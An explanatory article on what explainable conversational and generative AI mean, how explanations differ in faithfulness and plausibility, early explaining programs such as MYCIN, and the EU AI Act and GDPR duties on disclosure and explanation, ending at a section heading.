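# Explainable Conversational AI and Explainable Generative AI: What the Terms Mean, How They Are Built and Whether They Help Users

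## What explainable conversational AI and explainable generative AI mean

Explainable conversational AI is the goal of building chatbots and other systems that people talk to so that users can understand and check their responses. Explainable generative AI is the same goal for any system that produces text, images or computer code. The two overlap heavily because most chatbots now run on generative models. Both come out of explainable AI (XAI), a research field that at first dealt mostly with programs that sort or score things, such as one that rates loan applications by risk.

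A language model is a neural network. Training adjusts its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until it predicts well which word or fragment of a word comes next in a text. To write, the model predicts one fragment, adds it to the text and predicts the next. A chatbot is the program that passes the user's message to the model, and it may do other work first. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) describes a common case, called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program searches the web, adds what it finds to the model's input and instructs the model to answer from that text. Many image generators use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a picture, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step, guided by the user's description.

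There is more to explain about a generated text or picture than about a score. Schneider points out that a generated image carries millions of bits of information, while a yes-or-no decision carries one. Nobody can take in the reasons for every detail, so a useful explanation has to focus on a property that the user cares about, such as a gloomy tone. Generative models also produce their output partly at random, so the same request can bring a different result the next time. *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a systematic review from the University of Jyväskylä, treats this randomness as a main reason why methods from the older field transfer badly.

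### Three kinds of system under similar names

Some chatbots explain their own answers. Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, wrote replies for a search assistant that states its source, its confidence and the possible flaws in its answer. *Towards Explainable and Safe Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (2023) describes a chatbot whose follow-up questions connect to clinical guidelines such as PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire.

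Conversational XAI, by contrast, uses dialogue as the interface for explaining a model, often a different model from the one doing the talking. Garofalo, Fantini and colleagues, in *Conversational XAI*, give the example of a chatbot about the Titanic. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, estimated a passenger's chance of surviving the sinking, and users asked the chatbot about the estimate ("What makes me most likely to survive?"). *Conversational Explanations* (2025) draws on research on human explanation to argue that this method is attractive because people already explain things to one another through questions and follow-up questions. It also describes the practice as being at an early stage, with dialogue systems that fill in templates and handle only a fixed set of queries.

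Garofalo and colleagues define such a system formally, as a set of six parts:

$$CXAI = \langle DS, b, E, R, M, D \rangle$$

*DS* is the dialogue system, and *b* is the black-box model, whose workings users cannot follow. *E* is a set of at least one explainer, a method that extracts explanations from *b*. *R* is a set of routines, such as the questions a physician asks at every diagnosis, and may be empty. *M* contains at least one measure of how reliable an explanation is, and *D* is the data used to train *b*, if it is still available. In a chatbot that explains itself, one language model serves as *DS*, *b* and *E*, so there is no independent explainer. This is the best reason for keeping the two uses apart, though not everyone does. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026), for example, applies the name conversational XAI to a travel assistant that explains its own recommendation.

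Generative AI can also explain things to people without describing any model. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, call this "Explanatory AI". In their scheme, it addresses the question "Why does this make sense?", while XAI addresses "How did the model arrive at this output?" Their hypothetical example is a system that recommends a change in a patient's medication. A standard XAI method would return scores for age (+0.12), blood pressure (−0.08) and kidney function (+0.15). A clinician wants to know why the change makes medical sense for this patient, which a language model can explain using medical knowledge and the patient's circumstances.

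A single lending decision may need both kinds of explanation: a report for the lender's auditor on which factors moved the score, and a readable account of the refusal for the applicant. Meske and colleagues sort explanations by the purpose they serve and offer no scale for classifying whole systems. They drew on theory, fieldwork with six nursing staff in Germany and interviews with six AI experts. This is thin support for a new paradigm but enough to show that clinicians and auditors want different things. An excellent account of the medicine can mislead a reader into believing that the software reasoned the same way.

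### A definition that has not settled

Schneider defines explainable generative AI (GenXAI) as techniques that produce explanations to help people understand AI, whether a single output or the whole model. The definition is broad enough to include a language model's explanation of its own answer, a method that inspects the network's internals, and a prompt that restricts the model to a supplied set of facts. Schneider separately lists desirable qualities, such as verifiability, that distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

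The Jyväskylä review *Explainable Generative AI*, which screened 261 articles and kept 63, calls the area "conceptually unsettled", and its own definitions of explainability conflict. In one passage, explainability means giving understandable reasons why a model produced a particular output. A few paragraphs later, the review rejects justifying a single output as a definition and calls for an account of how probabilities and internal representations shape a whole family of possible outputs. That account suits a researcher who studies the model, but someone who has just read an answer about a drug dose needs to know why the model gave that answer.

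Garofalo and colleagues found no accepted definition of conversational XAI either, which is why they wrote their formula. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with nearly fifty authors, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers use the field's basic terms inconsistently. They offer their own glossary as provisional.

### What there is to explain about one answer

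In the broad sense, an explanation is an answer to a why, how or what-if question about a system or its output. Very different things fit that description. For example, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) used this question with participants: has Paris hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo? Suppose a chatbot answers that it has.

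It could add that Paris hosted the Games in 1900, 1924 and 2024, and Tokyo in 1964 and 2021. This is a justification, which explains why an answer is correct, regardless of what led the model to give it. Anyone can check it against an almanac without knowing anything about language models.

A process explanation would instead describe what in the model or system caused the output. The model may have recalled the dates and counted them, repeated a sentence from a web page the chatbot had fetched, or been inclined to answer yes because of how the question was worded. The list of years fits all of these equally well, so a reader cannot tell from it which of them happened.

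The user may also need to know what kind of system they are using. If a chatbot cannot search the web and its model's training text ended before the 2024 Games, it could count two Games for each city and answer no. The cut-off date and the lack of a search tool do not explain how the model produced this answer, but they give the user a good reason to check it.

Kim and colleagues, who later tested how such supporting details change what people do, carefully distinguish the first two. They use "explanation" to mean the grounds for an answer, without assuming anything about whether those grounds also describe how the model reached it, so their explanations are justifications in the sense used here. Meske and colleagues trace the distinction to Swartout, who in 1983 separated explaining what a program does from justifying why that behaviour is appropriate.

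In conversation, the two kinds of explanation are hard to tell apart because one sentence can pass for either. In a scenario that Mathur and Desai constructed from existing research, a man called David asks a travel assistant why it picked a destination. It replies that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors, so it put family-friendly parks ahead of cities. The reply is worded like a process explanation ("so I prioritized"). But the model may have selected the destination for other reasons and then found remarks in the conversation that fit, and David cannot tell whether it did.

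Łajewska and colleagues instead distinguish informational transparency, which concerns the limits and pitfalls of a given response, from functional understanding of what a system can do and mechanistic understanding of how it works. Their search assistant provides only informational transparency. Its notes on source and confidence help a reader judge whether an answer is sound, but they don't explain why the system gave that answer.

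A generated image of a street usually has no fact to get right, so justifying it means explaining why it suits the request. Two invented examples from Schneider show how this differs from explaining what caused the image. "A red car makes the image more vivid" would be a reason to like the choice. The statement that a snowy landscape appeared because the prompt contained the word "bright" is a claim about cause, which an engineer could test by removing the word.

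### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Transparency, in its most useful sense, is how much the people a system concerns can find out about its design, training data, sources and known limits. Interpretability is how easily a person can understand a model's workings by looking at them directly, as one can with a short decision tree. Explainability is the capacity to give people understandable reasons for what a system does, even when they cannot understand its workings by looking at them.

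Several recent works distinguish interpretability from explainability in similar ways. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, treat interpretability as a passive property of a model and explainability as an active process that somebody has to carry out. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that explainability methods work from outside the model and need not reveal any internal mechanism.

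Authors disagree most about what transparency means. In *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026), transparency means disclosing a system's technical properties, and explainability goes further by making the reasons behind decisions clear. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) ties transparency to how well people can inspect and understand a model's internal representations and decisions, which makes it nearly a synonym for interpretability. Afroogh and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires internal logic to be fully visible and comprehensible, so that an observer can trace the whole path from any input to its output.

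The choice of definition matters because a buyer who asks for "a transparent model" and a supplier who promises one may have different products in mind. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, is open-weight, which means anyone can download its 671 billion numerical parameters. Hohensinner and colleagues class such models as transparent. By the standard of Afroogh and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 is a black box, since nobody can follow a decision through that many numbers.

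Sources disagree about which term, "interpretability" or "explainability", covers how a system works and which covers why it produced an output. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "interpretability" for how models operate in general and "explainability" for why a model produced a specific output. In *Transparency vs. Explainability vs. Interpretability*, a page of notes that appears to follow the vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explainability instead covers how the system made a decision, while interpretability covers why it made that decision and what the output means for the user. There is fair agreement, however, that publishing documents about a system is a separate task from accounting for its outputs. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework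 that the institute is now revising, lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, trust and reliance

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. If a chatbot attributes its advice to a medical guideline, and the advice changes when an engineer deletes the guideline from the model's input, the explanation has passed one test of faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader. The chatbot's explanation would be just as convincing to a patient if the model had ignored the guideline.

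Ziems and colleagues warn that the step-by-step reasoning language models write out can misrepresent how they reached an answer, and that people may trust it because it reads well. An accurate explanation can also fail if the user doesn't understand it, as in another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios. Margaret, who is 72, asks a health app why it raised a concern, and it lists her reported fatigue, an average blood pressure of 142/91 and a medication adherence score of 61%. She reads the explanation twice, does not understand it and never mentions the concern to her doctor.

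Schneider treats plausibility, persuasiveness and understandability as one quality. They are better kept separate, because a reader can fully understand an explanation and still find it unconvincing, which is what a designer should want when the answer is wrong.

Afroogh and colleagues doubt that a black box can ever have a fully faithful explanation. Their argument concerns explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the first. If the imitation matched the original completely, they reason, the original would already be interpretable and the imitation would be unnecessary. A useful imitation must therefore differ from the original, and it is unfaithful to the extent that it does. This argument counts against any claim to have explained a whole model, but it has less force against narrower claims. For example, the engineer who deleted the guideline learned one true thing about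 what caused the advice without copying the model.

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is acting on its output. A nurse may distrust a chatbot but still follow its dosing advice because there is nobody else to ask. Afroogh and colleagues use a narrower sense, in which reliance rests on consistent performance and outputs that people can verify. This definition requires good grounds for reliance, so it leaves no convenient term for acting on a bad answer. Kim and colleagues use the word neutrally, which lets them distinguish appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones, from overreliance, which means accepting wrong ones.

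Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. For example, a user might believe a chatbot about common drugs but check its answers about rare ones, having learned that it does worse there. Calibrating trust is different from increasing it. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* reports that the literature often presents explainability as a prerequisite for trust, and that better explainability brings greater acceptance and wider adoption. Greater acceptance is harmful, however, when the system is often wrong.

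### From explanation afterwards to transparency by design

A post-hoc explanation is given after the output, for a system that wasn't designed to be inspected. For example, a user asks a chatbot why it recommended a hotel, and it writes a paragraph of reasons. When a model explains its own output like this, the explanation is called a self-explanation. Design-level transparency means building the system so that its sources, steps or internal parts are open to inspection from the start. For example, a benefits office might make decisions using a published list of rules and have a chatbot explain them.

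Systems between these ends vary in how closely what they show the user is tied to how they produced the output.

| What the user can inspect | When it arises | Its tie to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | After the output | None guaranteed; the output would stand without it |
| Input attribution: scores for how much each part of the input contributed | After the output | An estimate from calculations on the model |
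| Source citation that the system looks up afterwards | After the output | The document may support the statement but played no part in producing it |
| Reasoning trace: the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer | Before the answer | The model has the text in its input when it answers, and may or may not depend on it |
| Source citation to a document retrieved beforehand | Before the answer | The document was in the input; the model may or may not have used it |
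| Readable component, such as a rule or a small decision tree | Part of the system from the start | The component itself produces its share of the output |

Input attribution and source citation are easy to confuse because people call both "attribution". Input attribution scores parts of the input, such as the words of a prompt, by their effect on the answer. A source citation links a statement in the answer to a document that should support it, but a document can support a statement without having affected the model.

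Citations appear in two places in the table because Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish two ways of producing them. Some systems retrieve documents first and then answer with those documents as context, so the record of sources exists before the answer does. Others write the answer first and then search for documents that justify it, which Hohensinner and colleagues say only simulates tracing. They hold that a retrieval system's answer can naturally be attributed to a document because the system supplied that document as context. Ziems and colleagues disagree, because nothing guarantees that the model used what it received. Their argument is stronger, since the system's log proves only that a document reached the model, and it takes an experiment to find out whether a sentence in the answer came from that document.

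Reasoning traces raise a similar doubt. The model generates a trace before its answer and can draw on it while writing the answer, but the trace may still leave out a consideration that determined the answer. Many products show users only a reasoning summary, a shortened version of the trace, which can omit more.

Garofalo and colleagues place algorithms that produce inherently interpretable models at the far end of the range. Some researchers prefer such models to any explanation produced after the fact. Large language models are not inherently interpretable, but Hohensinner and colleagues suggest that builders can still make parts of the surrounding system readable with rules that guide the reasoning, constrained modules or simple decision layers. In the benefits office, a caseworker could then read the rule used to refuse a claim, though the language model that worded the letter would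 still be opaque.

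## How explainability became a requirement in design and in law

Readable rules like the benefits office's are an old idea. The first programs that could explain their own behaviour ran on instructions written by people, so they could explain an answer by showing the instructions behind it. Programs that learn from data later outperformed them but had no such instructions to show, and demand for explanations grew. European legislators have since turned part of that demand into law, but most of the duties that now apply to chatbots are about telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and few are about explaining its answers.

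### Programs that could show their rules

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, opened his 1966 paper on ELIZA with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". ELIZA was one of the first chatbots, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could pick out the word "hate" and return "What makes you think I hate you". Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not a person. He wanted readers who saw the program's procedures to think "I could have written that" and stop calling it intelligent. He wrote that ELIZA worked by concealing how little it understood, and that a more useful successor would have to reveal its misunderstandings.

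Weizenbaum explained ELIZA in print, but SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd described in his 1971 MIT thesis, could answer questions about why it had acted as it did. Users typed English commands to a simulated robot arm that moved coloured blocks. The program broke each command into goals and subgoals and recorded which goal had led to each action. To stack a block, for example, it first had to clear the block's top, which meant finding space for whatever was sitting there. When a user asked why it had moved a pyramid, it looked one level up in the record and named the goal, such as clearing a cube. Each further "why?" moved it up another level until it reached the top and replied that the user had asked for it. No one's welfare depended on the program's actions, and Winograd took its answers as evidence that it had connected language with action.

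Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for severe infections. They wanted the program to explain its advice so that a doctor could examine it before accepting or rejecting it. MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. Under one rule, if a patient had a primary bloodstream infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the organism probably entered through the gut, there was suggestive evidence that it was *Bacteroides*, with a strength of 0.7 on a scale where 1 meant certainty.

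MYCIN worked backwards from possible conclusions and prompted the doctor for the facts its rules needed, such as where the organism had probably entered the body. A doctor who typed WHY in response saw the rule the program was trying to apply, including the conditions already established and the conclusion that would follow. Typing WHY again showed the rule that needed that conclusion. With HOW, the doctor picked a conclusion and the program listed the rules that had led to it. In a survey that Randy Teach and Shortliffe published in 1981, physicians rated the ability to explain advice as the most important feature a consultation program could have.

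These were faithful process explanations, because the rule on the screen was the one the program had run. Doctors could also understand the rule, because a person had written it in medical terms. An engineer can accurately log every multiplication behind a neural network's answer, but no line in the log corresponds to "the organism entered through the gut", because training set the network's parameters and no person gave them a medical meaning. Someone has to interpret the log to get reasons from it, and that interpretation can be wrong.

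When William Clancey tried to turn MYCIN into a tutor for medical students, he found that its rule traces left out the reasons for the rules. His example, in a 1983 paper, was a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can permanently discolour developing teeth, but the program did not contain this reason, so a student who asked why got the rule back. A modern chatbot will produce a fluent justification for almost anything, but unlike MYCIN it has no readable record of what caused its answer.

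### From DARPA's programme to chatbots

By the mid-2010s neural networks recognised images and speech far better than hand-written rules ever had. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced its Explainable AI programme in August 2016 and funded research teams from 2017 to 2021. It had in mind an intelligence analyst whose software recommends footage for attention and an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle, both of whom would have to answer for what followed. DARPA therefore asked for methods that kept the accuracy of machine learning while letting these users understand the system, manage it and trust it appropriately. It wanted users to be able to find out why the system had not done something else, when it tends to fail and how to correct an error.

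Some DARPA-backed teams altered neural networks to make their internal features easier to label, others worked on models with a readable structure, and others treated the model as a black box and fitted a simpler model to its behaviour. DARPA also required teams to test their explanations on people, which earlier builders had rarely done. Its goal that users trust a system "appropriately" was more demanding than persuading doctors to accept a consultation program, because an explanation could now fail by making a user trust the system too much.

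After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, students, patients and office workers began to want explanations so that they could check facts, sources and advice on any subject. Most of DARPA's teams had worked with systems that classify pictures or choose actions, and specialists had built the explanations separately. A chatbot user can type "why?" and the chatbot explains its own answer. Producing an explanation now takes almost no effort, but it has become harder to find out whether the explanation is true.

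The European Commission, which drafts EU law, had already proposed in 2021 that people should be told when they are talking to a machine. Legislators added a duty to mark machine-generated text, images and sound during the negotiations that followed ChatGPT's release.

### The duties in force and those still to come

The resulting AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It places duties on providers, which develop a system or have one developed and market it under their own name, and on deployers, which use a system professionally. Providers outside the EU must comply if people in the EU use their system's output. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act.

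| Provision | Who owes it to whom | What they owe | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider of a chatbot or agent, to the people who interact with it | Notice that they are interacting with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Provider of a generative system, to anyone who comes across its output | A machine-readable mark and a means of detecting it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
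| AI Act, Article 50(3) | Deployer of a system that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data, to the people exposed | Notice that the system is operating | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployer, to its audience | A label on deepfakes and on some texts about public matters | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system, to its deployer | A system transparent enough for its output to be interpreted, with instructions | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
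| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer of certain high-risk systems, to a person affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice probably 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation in control of personal data, to the person that an automated decision concerns | Meaningful information about the logic involved | 25 May 2018 |

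Only the last three rows concern explanation, and they may never apply to a company that runs an ordinary chatbot. The company must still comply with Article 50.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, explain how the Commission interprets Article 50. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In a covering communication, the European Commission (2026) postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The guidelines appear to have been adopted since then. The Commission's web page for them, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

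### How a chatbot must identify itself

Providers must design chatbots so that people learn they are interacting with an AI system no later than the start of the first exchange. An opening message or a banner with the words "You are interacting with an AI system" is usually enough. The European Commission considers several common practices insufficient on their own, including a sentence in the terms and conditions, the bare word "assistant", a distinctive tone on a phone line, and a watermark that only software can detect. The statement "this system uses LLMs" (large language models) is also insufficient, because it names a technology without making clear that the user is interacting with an AI system.

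The Commission expects reminders after the first notice where users are more likely to be misled or to become attached, for example when a chatbot gives health, legal or financial advice, handles complaints or acts as a companion. Children, elderly people and users in distress may also need reminders. A chatbot must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is or seems likely to be confused about it.

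The Act waives the notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with a machine, a test that comes from consumer law. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly and does not assume that people who know chatbots exist will recognise one in a given exchange. The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers and a diagnostic aid for trained health professionals, but not a customer helpdesk open to the public. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent, but a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still carry the notice.

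The duty applies only to direct, two-way interaction. It does not cover translation tools, text completion or searches that generate nothing new. It also does not cover an AI draft that a customer-service employee properly reviews and sends, if that employee is the customer's main contact. A company cannot avoid the duty merely because an employee could have stepped in.

AI agents raise a harder problem because they may deal with people who never chose to use them. An agent carries out tasks such as booking a table, answering letters or negotiating a contract, and its provider often cannot know in advance whom it will contact. In that case, according to the European Commission, the provider must build and instruct the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. The agent should also say whom it is acting for, and identify itself to the person who gave it the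 task at key steps, such as when it seeks authorisation or reports back.

The advice to name the principal goes further than the wording of Article 50(1), which requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system. The advice is sensible, because a restaurant that takes a booking needs to know who is responsible for it, but a provider could argue in court that the Act does not require this disclosure.

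### How generated content is marked

A provider must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as artificial. It may hide a watermark in the content, attach metadata (data about the file, stored with it) or combine techniques. People who come across the content also need a way to check it, so marking alone does not satisfy the Act. The European Commission requires that they have access to a detection tool with results a person can read. Together, the mark and detector must be effective, reliable, robust against alteration and attack, and interoperable with other providers' tools, as far as technically feasible.

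The marking duty in Article 50(2) does not apply to source code, very short outputs such as captions, or standard editing that does not substantially change the input. An agent's intermediate reasoning trace also needs no mark unless it becomes content for people to read. The provider does not have to keep a full history of where the content came from and how it changed.

A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out one way to comply. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), providers who follow it apply several layers of machine-readable marking, and deployers add visible labels. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more requests for information from the authorities.

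Deployers are mainly responsible for the labels that people can see. A company that publishes a deepfake (artificial or altered images, audio or video that could pass for authentic) must disclose what it is. The same applies to generated text that is published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. According to the European Commission's FAQ page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, so a spelling check does not count as review.

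The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply with the machine-readable marking requirement, a deadline that has just passed. The extension applied only to marking, so older chatbots had no extra time to identify themselves as AI. Nobody has to mark content generated before August. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

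### Why disclosure is not explanation

A chatbot can satisfy all of this without ever giving a reason for what it writes. Suppose it tells a patient to double a dose. Article 50 entitles the patient to know that a machine wrote the advice, and requires the provider to mark the text as artificial. It does not entitle the patient to know which guideline the advice rests on, how confident the system is or what in the question led to the advice. The required notice about emotion recognition is even more limited. The European Commission points out that a deployer must tell people that such a system is operating but need not say what it is for.

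The European Commission, following the Act's preamble, describes the notice as a way to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust in what the system produces, but the notice can only partly achieve this. It can make people more careful in general, which is useful if they would otherwise have believed that a doctor was replying. However, the same notice appears above right and wrong answers, so it cannot help readers tell them apart. To calibrate their trust in a particular answer, readers need information about that answer.

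The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters their recommender systems use to rank content, but Article 50 of the AI Act does not require a comparable explanation of a chatbot's answers.

### The duties that do concern explanation

The AI Act's rules on explanation apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of certain regulated products, or are such products themselves, like some medical devices (Annex I of the Act). The others are used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, grading students, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits.

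Article 13 protects the organisation that uses such a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the current text requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", any technical capability that helps to explain its output. The Act does not prescribe a method, so a hospital could receive a readable model, a tool that scores the inputs, or good documentation of where a black box tends to fail, and could dispute with its supplier whether that was sufficient, but the article does not require anyone to give the patient an explanation.

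Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right also applies when a human official made the final decision using the system's output.

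It does not clearly require an account of how the model reached its output. The statement "The system ranked your application 212th, and we interviewed the top 50" describes the system's role, but it leaves out some of the main elements of the decision if those include the reasons for the ranking. An applicant has a good argument that they do, because a ranking without reasons is hardly a meaningful explanation, but the text does not settle the question.

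In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union postponed Article 13 and the other core rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not start until December 2027. The most natural reading is that nobody can use the right it grants before then. A claimant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

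Under the amended transition rule, if a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this could deny a job applicant the Article 86 right against an employer that bought its software in 2026 and never altered it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

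For now, the strongest right to an explanation in EU law comes from the GDPR. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether an organisation has used automated decision-making on them and, if so, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers argued for years over whether "meaningful information" meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

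On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on a woman's request to know how a credit agency had assessed her. A mobile phone company had refused the woman, who was in Austria, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the agency, Dun & Bradstreet, found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

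The agency had also claimed trade secrecy. The Court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal its secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs in each case the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. National law may not give trade secrecy automatic priority.

The phrase "actually applied" requires something close to faithfulness, so a plausible account of why such a customer might be a poor risk would not be enough. However, the Court did not require a complete account of the model. The statement "with an income €300 higher, you would have passed" can be true and useful without revealing anything about the model's internal workings.

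The GDPR right may not apply when a human takes part in the decision, which leaves a large gap. The Court narrowed this gap in an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), by holding that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A decision may therefore fall outside the rule if an official weighs the software's recommendation against other evidence, but not necessarily if the official approves whatever the software recommends.

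A separate proposal to amend the GDPR could weaken this right by letting organisations refuse, delay or charge for access requests that they consider abusive, excessive or unrelated to data protection. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected in March, arguing that the change would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing and discrimination.

### When a chatbot falls under them

Whether Article 86 or the GDPR entitles a person to reasons depends on how somebody uses the chatbot's output. When a person asks a general chatbot which city has hosted more Olympic Games, neither entitles them to reasons, because no organisation is taking a decision about them. The same is usually true when the chatbot gives bad medical advice, however serious the consequences, because the user decides whether to follow it.

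By contrast, a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their replies falls under Annex III, because evaluating candidates is one of the uses listed there. From December 2027, the provider of a new system will have to give the employer the transparency that Article 13 requires, and a rejected applicant will be able to invoke Article 86. If the employer rejects everyone below a certain score without looking further, the applicant can already rely on the GDPR.

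Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation also takes on a provider's duties if it changes an existing system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Suppose the benefits office stops using its published rules and instructs a general-purpose chatbot to assess claims. Once the high-risk rules apply, the office, and not only the company that trained the model, would be responsible for transparency.

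The office would also struggle to answer a refused claimant under the GDPR. A general language model has no readable procedure that the office could report, and the model's explanation of its own answer may not reflect how it produced that answer. The office could change one fact at a time and see whether the answer changes, which is the kind of information the Court had in mind. It would have to repeat each test because the same claim may produce different answers. The legal task is much easier if the office keeps the rules and uses the chatbot only to word the letter.

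If a scoring system refuses a loan and a chatbot writes to the customer about it, the lender must explain the scoring system's decision. A chatbot given only the result and some general facts about lending can write a convincing letter that gives the wrong reason. The lender therefore has to supply the grounds that were actually used and check that the chatbot reports them.

A health chatbot that counts as a medical device may be high-risk under Annex I, in which case Article 13's protections for the hospital will take effect in August 2028. Article 86 covers only Annex III, so it gives the patient no right to an explanation unless the chatbot's use is also listed there, as emergency triage is.

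### Voluntary principles and standards

US law has no general counterpart to these rights. The best-known American text is a 2021 NIST report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by Jonathon Phillips, Carina Hahn and colleagues. It addresses directly what an explanation should be like, which the AI Act largely leaves open:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
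- **Meaningful:** the people it is intended for can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

The principles are deliberately separate. A system that gives any reason for its output satisfies the principle of explanation, even if the reason is false or unreadable. Explanation accuracy corresponds to faithfulness and differs from the accuracy of the answer, since a system can truthfully explain how it made a mistake. Under the knowledge limits principle, a chatbot should decline a question outside its competence, where an explanation might only make a bad answer more persuasive. Phillips and colleagues also compared machines with people and found that people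 often explain their own judgements unreliably, so a human expert is a weaker benchmark for explanation accuracy than one might expect.

NIST is not a regulator, so its four principles bind a supplier only if a contract or another rule adopts them. They also include no thresholds, so a buyer whose contract requires compliance with them still has to decide how accurate an explanation must be and who must be able to understand it.

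The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. A note adds that this answers the question "why?" without arguing that the chosen course was the best one, which separates explanation from justification much as MYCIN's critics did. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), which is devoted to explainability, describes the aims of different groups, such as developers, users and regulators, and the methods that can serve those aims at each stage of a system's life. It is a technical specification (TS), which ISO publishes when a subject is still developing or full agreement on a standard cannot be reached.

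These documents are also voluntary, and following them does not prove compliance with the AI Act. The Act does presume that a system following a harmonised standard meets the requirements that standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Without such a standard, a provider preparing for Article 13 has to decide what "sufficiently transparent" means for its product and be ready to defend that decision.

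## Writing a requirement that can be tested

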